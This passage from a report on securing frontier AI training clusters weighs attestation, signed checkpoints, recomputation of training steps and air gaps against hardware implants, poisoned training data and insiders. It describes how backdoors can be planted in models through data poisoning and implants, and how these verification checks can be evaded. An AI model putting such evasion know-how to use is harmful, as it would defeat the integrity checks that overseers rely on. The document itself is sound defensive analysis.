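Even the high figures may be unreliable. The combined firmware included both of the changes that the detector caught almost every time, yet it was caught less often. Thummala and colleagues call the result for the hidden command chance-level, but on their measure of how well the detector separates altered from clean firmware, guessing scores 0.5 and this test scored 0, so the altered measurements consistently looked more normal than the clean ones. Something besides malicious code, such as equipment drift between batches, may have affected the measurements, and it could have inflated the good results as well.

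All the measurements came from one chip in one session, and the researchers altered only its firmware, not its circuits. A GPU has billions of transistors, and its power draw swings by hundreds of watts, which could hide circuits as small as those Amgain and colleagues designed. The method may be more useful for the small controllers on a server board.

If the detection rates held there, screening 5,000 boards, five of them altered, would flag about 50 clean boards and probably four or five altered ones. The company would then have to image about 55 boards instead of 5,000.

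Chip makers can also look for tampering during production. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), a set of talks at a US government event, includes an IBM method that does this using production data, without destroying the chips. The speakers from Google and Microsoft said that cloud companies must verify their hardware but can't do it alone.

### How a machine measures its own firmware

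Checking firmware is easier than checking circuits, because a computer can read firmware and compute its digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if any part of the code changes. Engineers call this measuring the code. A machine with a root of trust does it every time it starts:

1. The root of trust runs first, using code that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip.
2. It checks the signature on the next piece of firmware, measures it, and records the fingerprint where later code can't erase it.
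3. That firmware runs, then measures the next piece before handing over control. This continues up to the operating system.
4. A separate computer, the verifier, sends the machine a random number. The machine signs the number together with the recorded fingerprints. This signed report is the attestation, and the random number stops an attacker from replaying an old one.
5. The verifier compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones. If they differ, the operator can keep the machine off the cluster's network.

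Altered firmware might try to report the approved fingerprint instead of its own. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust specified by the industry group CHIPS Alliance (2024), guards against this by making the signing key depend on the code. In simplified form,

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, h),

where s₀ is a secret inside the chip, h is the fingerprint of the firmware, and HMAC is a standard function that nobody can run backwards. The chip derives a signing key from s₁ and gives it to the firmware, but keeps s₀ hidden. Altered firmware has a different h, so it receives a different key and can't sign as the approved version.

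Attestation should catch firmware changed at the factory, in transit or in a spare part, as well as an old version that an attacker reinstalled to exploit its flaws. iLOBleed could fake a version number but not a fingerprint taken before it ran, so a root of trust outside the BMC should have exposed it. Google (2024) lists among the threats its servers should withstand firmware altered by a compromised manufacturer or during shipping. Its Titan security chips sit between the stored firmware and the components that load it, including the BMC.

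According to CHIPS Alliance, a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a root of trust on a separate chip by inserting a device into the board's wiring. Agents who open a shipment, as the NSA's did, have that access. The Caliptra root of trust is built into the processor or network chip itself, where tampering is much harder.

### What attestation misses

All of this depends on a sound root of trust. If it has a flaw, altered code may pass, as Binarly showed on a Supermicro board. An altered root of trust could run one piece of code and report the fingerprint of another. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection. They recommend testing a sample of accelerators before acceptance, to confirm that the chips produce valid attestations and reject unsigned firmware. Such tests would expose a broken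 security feature, but a carefully altered chip could pass them.

Attestation does not detect malicious firmware that the vendor signed, because the firmware's fingerprint is on the vendor's list. This could happen if a corrupt employee or an intruder changed the code before the vendor signed it. Caliptra lets a machine's owner require the owner's signature as well as the vendor's. The owner can then refuse a new version, but has to find the malicious code first.

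BMC firmware is particularly hard to examine this way because manufacturers ship it as one large signed image, which machines measure only as a whole (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). A talk on the CHIPS Alliance program for October 2026 proposed measuring each software package separately and listing the packages in a public log. The log would make it harder for an attacker to send one customer a special version unnoticed.

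Attestation covers code and settings but not circuits, so a network card with an added circuit could run genuine firmware and pass. A device that an attacker takes over after it starts could also pass, because the fingerprints describe only what the device loaded at startup.

An attacker might steal a device's secret before delivery and use it to sign false reports later. CHIPS Alliance recommends that buyers load fresh random numbers into each new chip, which uses them to create a key that the thief can't derive. The buyer must be sure during this step that it is communicating with the real chip. The method doesn't protect against someone who copies the secrets later, while the device is away for repair.

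### Open designs and their adoption by 2026

Most roots of trust are proprietary, so customers can't check them for flaws. OpenTitan and Caliptra are the main attempts to change that.

OpenTitan is a separate security chip. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* announced in March 2026 that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale and that Google expected to install it in its data centers later that year. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, has tested the actual chips. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how staff opened the chips, fired lasers at them to cause errors, and tried to extract keys from their power use and other emissions. The institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to several improvements for future chips. The institute worked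 with Google on the test, and its public accounts don't describe individual weaknesses, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were.

Caliptra is more relevant to AI accelerators because chip makers can build it into them. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA started the project in 2022. The specification lists commitments to use it in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips. Google says it protects processors, GPUs and its own AI accelerators. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, claims broad adoption but names no products. These sources show that the largest buyers and makers support Caliptra, but they don't show how many accelerators in working clusters contain it.

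Outsiders have examined the design unusually closely. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) reports independent audits of its circuits, permanent code and firmware, and Bryankel adds that outside firms have used mathematical proofs to check parts of its behaviour. But these reviews covered the design rather than the chips customers receive. A factory could still produce an altered chip, which only imaging would be likely to reveal.

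NVIDIA's recent GPUs can already attest to their own state, using an identity that the company puts into each chip during manufacture. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 system. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

Encryption of this kind could protect against an altered network card better than attestation can. If the accelerators encrypt gradients and add a code that reveals any change, the card can delay or destroy the gradients but can't alter them unnoticed. To protect a whole cluster, the accelerators would have to do this for traffic between racks too. Switches that sum gradients would still need to read them, so operators would have to trust those switches or do without them. Thiergart and colleagues also found gaps in the protections of Blackwell, the generation before Rubin. Its memory isolation depends on the host processor,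 and vendors' security promises generally exclude physical attacks.

### Signed checkpoints

A digital signature on each checkpoint is the simplest check of the model itself, which none of the checks above examine. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains a common format in which software computes a fingerprint of every file in the model, lists the fingerprints, and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that no file has changed since. NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends also signing checkpoints during training and verifying each one before the next stage uses it.

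Signing protects a checkpoint in storage and on its way out of the cluster, because verification would fail if a drive or a DPU changed the signed file. But a signature can't reveal changes that an implant made before signing, or show that the training behind the checkpoint was correct. The operator can narrow the first gap by computing the checkpoint's fingerprint as close to the accelerators as possible, on two machines with different firmware.

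### Recomputing part of the run

An operator can check the training itself by later rerunning parts of it on a second set of machines and comparing the results. The cluster records its data order, random numbers and checkpoints to make this possible.

The operator doesn't have to repeat everything. If a fraction f of the steps are altered and the operator checks k independently chosen steps, the chance of finding at least one altered step is

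P = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f = 0.1% and k = 3,000, P is about 95%. In a run of 100,000 steps, these checks repeat 3% of the work. The formula assumes that every check of an altered step detects the change. If a check detects it only half the time, P falls to about 78%, and the operator needs 6,000 checks to get back to 95%.

To repeat a step, the operator needs the weights from just before it, but saving them at every step would take up much of the cluster's time. Suppose the cluster saves a checkpoint every 500 steps, dividing the run into 200 segments. To reach a step within a segment, the operator has to start from the checkpoint before it. Since 3,000 scattered steps would fall in nearly every segment, checking them would mean repeating almost the whole run. Repeating six complete segments also covers 3,000 steps, and the chance of finding an altered step is still about 95% if the 100 altered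 steps are scattered, but it falls to 3% if the implant made all 100 changes within one segment.

The operator should therefore choose some segments at random and always add the riskiest ones. The last segment matters most, because nothing after it could undo a change. The choice must stay secret until the steps are finished, or an implant could behave correctly on just the segments due to be checked.

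*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes a similar combination for checking a company's account of how it trained a model. Repeating a segment of the training is the most reliable check but takes too much compute to do often, so the method also runs lighter tests on every segment, such as looking for unusual jumps in the loss and in how far the weights moved. These tests might detect a burst of large changes but might miss the backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted, which barely affected the loss.

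### Rounding differences and other suppliers' hardware

Repeating a step is simplest on the same kind of GPU, because healthy machines can then give identical results, as they did in Ma and colleagues' experiments. But machines of the same kind may also contain the same implant. fast16 exploited a similar weakness by spreading across a site.

Running the check on another supplier's accelerators makes a shared implant much less likely. But different chips round numbers differently, as Möller and colleagues' experiments showed. The operator must therefore accept small differences in the results, and an implant could hide a change among them.

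*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) studied this weakness in a scheme that verifies training by repeating logged steps. It found that a dishonest trainer could fake a record that passed, using a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. An implant's maker usually can't write the record, as the trainer in that study does, so the result probably overstates the danger from implants. It still shows that a check can fail even when the operator repeats the right steps.

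Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to remove the differences between GPUs' results. They computed at higher precision than the model needed, rounded the results, and shared a record of how the first machine had rounded the borderline cases. Three types of GPU then produced exactly the same trained models. But the larger of the two models had only 117 million weights, and NVIDIA made all three GPUs, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work at frontier scale or between suppliers.

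If exact agreement is impossible, an operator could record the difference found in each check, not just a pass or a fail. Averaging 3,000 independent differences would shrink random rounding errors by a factor of about 55 but would not shrink a deliberate error that always pointed the same way. The average could therefore reveal an error too small to detect in any single check. This method would work less well if the two suppliers' chips rounded in consistently different ways, and nobody seems to have tested it for this purpose.

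A second supplier protects against only some harms. Suppose each of two suppliers has an independent 1% chance of shipping an implant. The chance that at least one does is about 2%, so using both nearly doubles the risk from an implant that only has to crash the run. An implant could pass a comparison between the two suppliers only if both had shipped one, and the chance of that is 0.01%.

Real suppliers are not fully independent. TSMC makes chips for several competing companies, and servers from different brands may use the same BMC firmware. The choice of suppliers is also limited. Thiergart and colleagues ask for a diverse supply base only "where feasible", although they require two makers for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. Recomputation needs far fewer machines than training, so a company could train on one supplier's accelerators and buy a small checking cluster from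 another, though its engineers would have to make the training software work on both.

### Which defences still work behind an air gap

An air gap affects these defences very differently.

| Defence | What it may need from outside | What an isolated operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip imaging | A specialist laboratory | Send samples before installation |
| Attestation | The vendor's verification service, approved fingerprints and lists of withdrawn keys | Run a verifier inside and carry the lists in |
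| Signed checkpoints | In some set-ups, a public signing service | Use the company's own keys |
| Recomputation | Nothing once the hardware is in place | Run it on a separate cluster inside |
| Malware detection | Current data on threats | Carry the data in, with a delay |

An air gap makes attestation less convenient, more so than inspection or recomputation. NVIDIA runs a remote service to verify its GPUs' reports (dotmagazine, 2026), but an air-gapped cluster can't contact it. The operator can run a verifier inside the cluster instead, but its lists can go out of date, and the cluster might keep accepting firmware for weeks after the vendor found it to be dangerous. A local list of known devices avoids part of this problem. CHIPS Alliance suggests one for Caliptra because no general service exists for withdrawing the keys that owners create.

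Investigating a suspect device is harder too. An implant may have stored keys or other secrets in the device's memory, so sending the device to an outside laboratory could deliver them to the attacker. The operator may have to examine it on site, with less equipment and expertise.

Isolation does help defenders in some ways. Firmware in an air-gapped cluster should change only when staff carry in an update, so an unexpected fingerprint is more suspicious there than elsewhere.

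AI companies can also search firmware with their own models, which requires no outside connection. Moore's search of BMC firmware and the discovery of the 18-year-old UEFI flaw, both in 2026, showed how much AI models can find. But those searches looked for mistakes in firmware that vendors distribute to everyone, so they are weaker evidence that a model could find code somebody had tried to hide. A more promising use would be to read the firmware directly from a suspect chip, compare it with the vendor's copy, and have a model explain any difference. Operators should use a model trained on other hardware, in case the implant has already affected their own models.

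## How security assessments weigh the air gap

No company is publicly known to train frontier models behind a full air gap, so nobody can measure how well an air gap protects a model from tampering. Companies and governments rely on expert judgement instead. Experts who began by considering theft made isolation central to their plans, while those who began with tampering gave more attention to training data, firmware and checks on the finished model.

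### RAND's plan against theft

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, studied how an AI company could stop attackers from stealing its model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government security officials. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and, with the experts' help, estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They also described five security levels, one for each class. A system at Security Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

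RAND limited its study to theft, copying and imitation of weights. It acknowledged that integrity and availability matter too, but left them out. It also excluded poisoned training data, because poisoning is less likely to help someone steal weights.

At SL5, RAND would have the company keep its weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies in production use, and either buy hardware only from "an extremely reliable source" or develop its own. The hardware rule would make an implant less likely, whatever its purpose. But RAND's overview of the five levels includes no check on training arithmetic, which an operator would need to catch an implant that altered gradients.

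The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought that SL3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, would already stop every attacker. Others thought that no system could significantly hinder the most capable states. Some considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. They also disagreed widely about how feasible supply-chain attacks are, the question that matters most for implants. RAND's description of SL5 is therefore a compromise between these opinions, and RAND judged that no company could reach that level in 2024.

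RAND has since paid more attention to integrity. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running finished models that protects their confidentiality and integrity, partly with hardware that passes data only one way. The program for a July 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) lists a RAND researcher's talk titled "Integrity First: Receipts Not Vibes".

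### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit project that wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues published its first draft standard in March 2026, turning RAND's outline into detailed rules. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years to prepare. They expect companies to need SL5 as AI comes close to doing AI research by itself, because rival states would then have strong reasons to acquire such models or stop others from building them. Unlike RAND, they aim to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality.

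The network has no outside connections. Inside it, isolated sections called weight enclaves hold the most important models, and each enclave must stay within one site. Only code that staff have tested and signed may run in an enclave, so an attacker who reached the rest of the network could not simply start a program there to steal or alter the weights.

Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so stealing a whole model would take too long to be useful. The limit protects only against theft, because it doesn't apply to incoming data and sabotage doesn't require sending data out.

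Thiergart and colleagues mostly refer readers to SP 800-161, NIST's general guide to supply-chain risk, for guidance on hardware suppliers. Six of the draft's nine supply-chain controls are largely instructions to apply that guide, for example by keeping a list of suppliers, inspecting parts and screening out counterfeits. The guide is meant for organisations and systems of every kind, so a company that followed it would still have to work out how to inspect a GPU whose design it can't see. The draft is more specific about accelerators in weight enclaves, which must encrypt the data they send to one another and reject any firmware the manufacturer has not signed.

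The physical rules come from the US government's standards for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The rules that apply depend on whether a company is worried only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and some other threats. A company has to choose early, because the draft concentrates on measures that take years to plan and can't be added quickly. A company that built only to prevent theft might have to rebuild if sabotage turned out to be the greater danger.

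Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. They are also unsure whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data, or whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. These doubts concern staff, data and hardware, which an air-gapped cluster still has to bring in from outside.

RAND and the Task Force agree about isolation but did not reach that view independently. Both thanked Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud, for their contributions. The Task Force also exists to promote SL5, so its support for the air gap is weaker evidence than an independent assessment would be.

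### Assessments that start from tampering

Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned data as the main threat to integrity and think crude tampering with weights is easy to spot. They consider integrity much harder to verify during training than afterwards. The weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed version to compare them with.

Filters may not keep poisoned data out of an air-gapped cluster. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that an attacker could plant a backdoor by supplying a few hundred million poisoned tokens, even if a filter caught 99.9% of them. That is less than 0.001% of the 100 trillion tokens they assume for a very large model.

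They leave attacks on training infrastructure out of scope, including bugs that slow AI development, but call such attacks "quite plausible", especially during an intense AI race between the United States and China. Their ranking is therefore weak evidence that implants are unimportant, because they did not assess the kind of sabotage implants seem best suited to.

New Zealand's cyber security agency, NCSC-NZ, issued *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* in March 2026 with the NSA and six other agencies, as guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI. The guidance devotes about three pages each to training data and models, and one to infrastructure and hardware. The agencies advise organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems until it has passed tests for poisoning and other malicious content. They chose to focus on risks unique to AI and refer readers elsewhere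 for general supply-chain security, so the short treatment of hardware doesn't show that they consider it safe.

In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft released for comment in July, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) come closest to the argument about implants. They rank firmware threats among the most significant for AI data centers, naming BMCs, NICs, GPUs and storage controllers. They also warn that states and other attackers target servers, accelerators and network equipment to install backdoors or enable sabotage. In their view, the rush for AI hardware has left its supply chain concentrated and poorly secured.

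The draft mentions air gaps only in passing, as a way to keep training data untainted and legally compliant. It describes the danger from altered hardware but not how to keep that hardware out of a cluster, because a separate effort will cover supply chains, staff and building controls.

| Assessment | Who produced it | Threat it puts first | Treatment of integrity | Role of the air gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
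| RAND | Research organisation, with expert interviews | Theft of weights | Acknowledged but left out | Required for stored weights at the highest level |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Nonprofit task force, with AI companies' security staff | Theft or sabotage by the most capable states | One of three aims | Required |
| Banerjee and Aarne | Think tank | Poisoned training data | The main subject | Not one of their four main defences |
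| NCSC-NZ | Eight government agencies | Risks specific to AI, especially in data and models | Covered alongside confidentiality and availability | Isolated systems for testing outside data |
| Guo and Tomlinson | US standards agency | Many threats, with firmware among the most significant | Covered alongside theft and outages | Mentioned in passing |

### Would a rival state sabotage a training run?

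Preparing a hidden attack on an AI cluster would be expensive and risky, so a state would need a strong motive. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states have one. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A state that built AI far more capable than people could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.
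2. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would try to prevent it.
3. They could do so, because AI projects depend on large data centers, power supplies and staff that are hard to protect completely.
4. Each state should therefore expect sabotage if it tries to pull far ahead, and this expectation should discourage it from trying.

They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage they describe starts with insiders tampering with weights or data and hackers quietly spoiling a training run. It escalates to open attacks on power and cooling, and finally to missile strikes.

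Critics doubt that this would work as deterrence. A missile launch is easy to see, but AI progress is gradual and happens inside companies, so a rival might act too late or respond to a false alarm. An air gap would make progress even harder to observe. Sabotage might also cause only a short delay, because a company can restart from a checkpoint or move to another site. And an attack on a nuclear power could lead to war. Stuxnet hit a country much weaker than its suspected makers, and fast16 probably did too. Banerjee and Aarne likewise expect fear of retaliation to restrain states considering attacks on US companies.

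A hidden implant seems especially unsuitable for deterrence. A state that announced one would prompt its rival to search for it. The air gap might also prevent the state from holding the implant back if the rival agreed to stop, or from triggering it if the rival refused.

These objections matter less if a state only wants to slow its rival down. It would then have no reason to announce the implant, and even a delay of a few months might be worth the expense. Stuxnet and Volt Typhoon show that states are willing to prepare covert sabotage years in advance. The motive is therefore plausible even if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are wrong about deterrence.

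### What isolation adds to a model's integrity

An air gap stops attackers from using the internet to replace a model, edit the training code or install altered firmware. It also makes live control of an implant very difficult, but it gives little protection against altered hardware, poisoned data or disloyal staff.

Preventing theft can also prevent tampering. Banerjee and Aarne open with an imagined attack in which Chinese agents steal AI engineers' passwords, break into the company's network and copy the software that filters its training data. They then write poisoned text that the filters will accept and post it in public code repositories. An air gap around the filtering software would make it much harder to copy. The agents could still post poisoned text, but they would have to guess what the filters accept. Similarly, stolen training code or an early checkpoint could help an attacker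 design a more precise implant.

Isolation makes daily work much harder. Under the Task Force's draft, engineers could not use interactive coding tools inside a weight enclave, and two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times in areas that hold protected information. Transfers between enclaves that exceed the data limit would travel on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites might exchange gradients by drive once a day. Guo and Tomlinson point out that companies train across sites to get around limits on power and cooling, so the restriction on transfers could hurt them. RAND's SL5 puts security so far ahead of availability that engineers could not connect an outside device even to fix an urgent fault.

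No published estimate of the total cost of isolation seems to exist. For scale, if isolation left 100,000 accelerators idle for one extra day a month, at $2 an hour each, the idle time would cost about $58 million a year. The company would also pay for buildings and guards, and its research would be slower.

How much protection the company gets in return depends on how likely a remote attack is compared with the other routes. Suppose an attacker who wants to tamper with a model has a 10% chance of succeeding through poisoned data, 5% through staff and 2% through altered hardware, and that these chances are independent. Suppose also that an air gap cuts the chance of a successful remote attack to 1%, and that the same money could instead halve the risks from data and staff. The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds.

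| What the company pays for | If a remote attack would otherwise have a 20% chance | If it would otherwise have a 3% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33% | 19% |
| Air gap | 17% | 17% |
| Better protection against data and staff attacks | 27% | 12% |
| Both | 10% | 10% |

These probabilities are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on how easily attackers can reach a company over the internet. A company they can easily reach gains most from an air gap, while one that already keeps them out gains more from checking its data and staff.

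### The case for building it anyway

RAND's judgement supports building the air gap first, at least against the strongest attackers. Its researchers thought standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. If that is still true, a company worried about such states is closer to the table's middle column than the right-hand one.

An air gap also gives defenders fewer things to watch. Attackers have to use deliveries, drives, approved data or people, all of which guards and engineers can inspect, though imperfectly. If something changes unexpectedly inside the cluster, defenders can compare the change with a fairly short list of things that recently came in.

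The air gap would also protect the company against theft. If the company would build it for that reason alone, the protection against sabotage costs nothing extra. An air gap that seems too expensive as a defence against sabotage might still be worth buying once the company counts both benefits.

Finally, losing live control most hinders an attacker who wants to subvert a model. Isolation therefore helps most against this use of an implant, which is one of the most harmful and already looks the hardest to carry out.

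### The case for spending the money elsewhere

Many of the alternatives to an air gap would work against an implant whether or not the cluster is connected to the internet. Repeating parts of the training on different hardware could reveal altered gradients, and signed checkpoints could reveal changes to a stored model, while an air gap reveals neither.

Others would reduce the chance that an altered device arrives. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published Banerjee and Aarne's report, recommends in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that governments find out which data center components come from China and shift production to more trusted places. This could be slow and expensive, and someone could still alter a device in a trusted country or on the way to the buyer, as the NSA did with American-made routers.

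*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and records of who entered the building. Outside auditors could then confirm how the data center is configured and what it is running. This would address insiders and altered firmware more directly than an air gap does, but like attestation alone, it would not detect altered circuits.

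Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust, in which every user, device and program must continually prove its identity and permissions, even inside the company's own network. They argue that firewalls and similar barriers are often inadequate against insiders, stolen passwords and supply-chain attacks. Zero trust would limit how far an attack could spread from a compromised BMC. It would be less useful against a NIC that altered the gradients it was supposed to carry, because the NIC would have permission to handle them.

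Banerjee and Aarne also recommend defences that assume some tampering will succeed. A company can restrict what a model may do and monitor its actions after release, and a government can buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. These measures protect against subversion by any route, including poisoned data, but they can't recover the time or money that a saboteur has wasted during training.

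Timing may matter as much as price. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research unless they change course. Secure buildings and new accelerators take years to plan, but a company can start signing checkpoints and rechecking training steps on its existing clusters. Those checks can protect models trained before an air-gapped site is ready.
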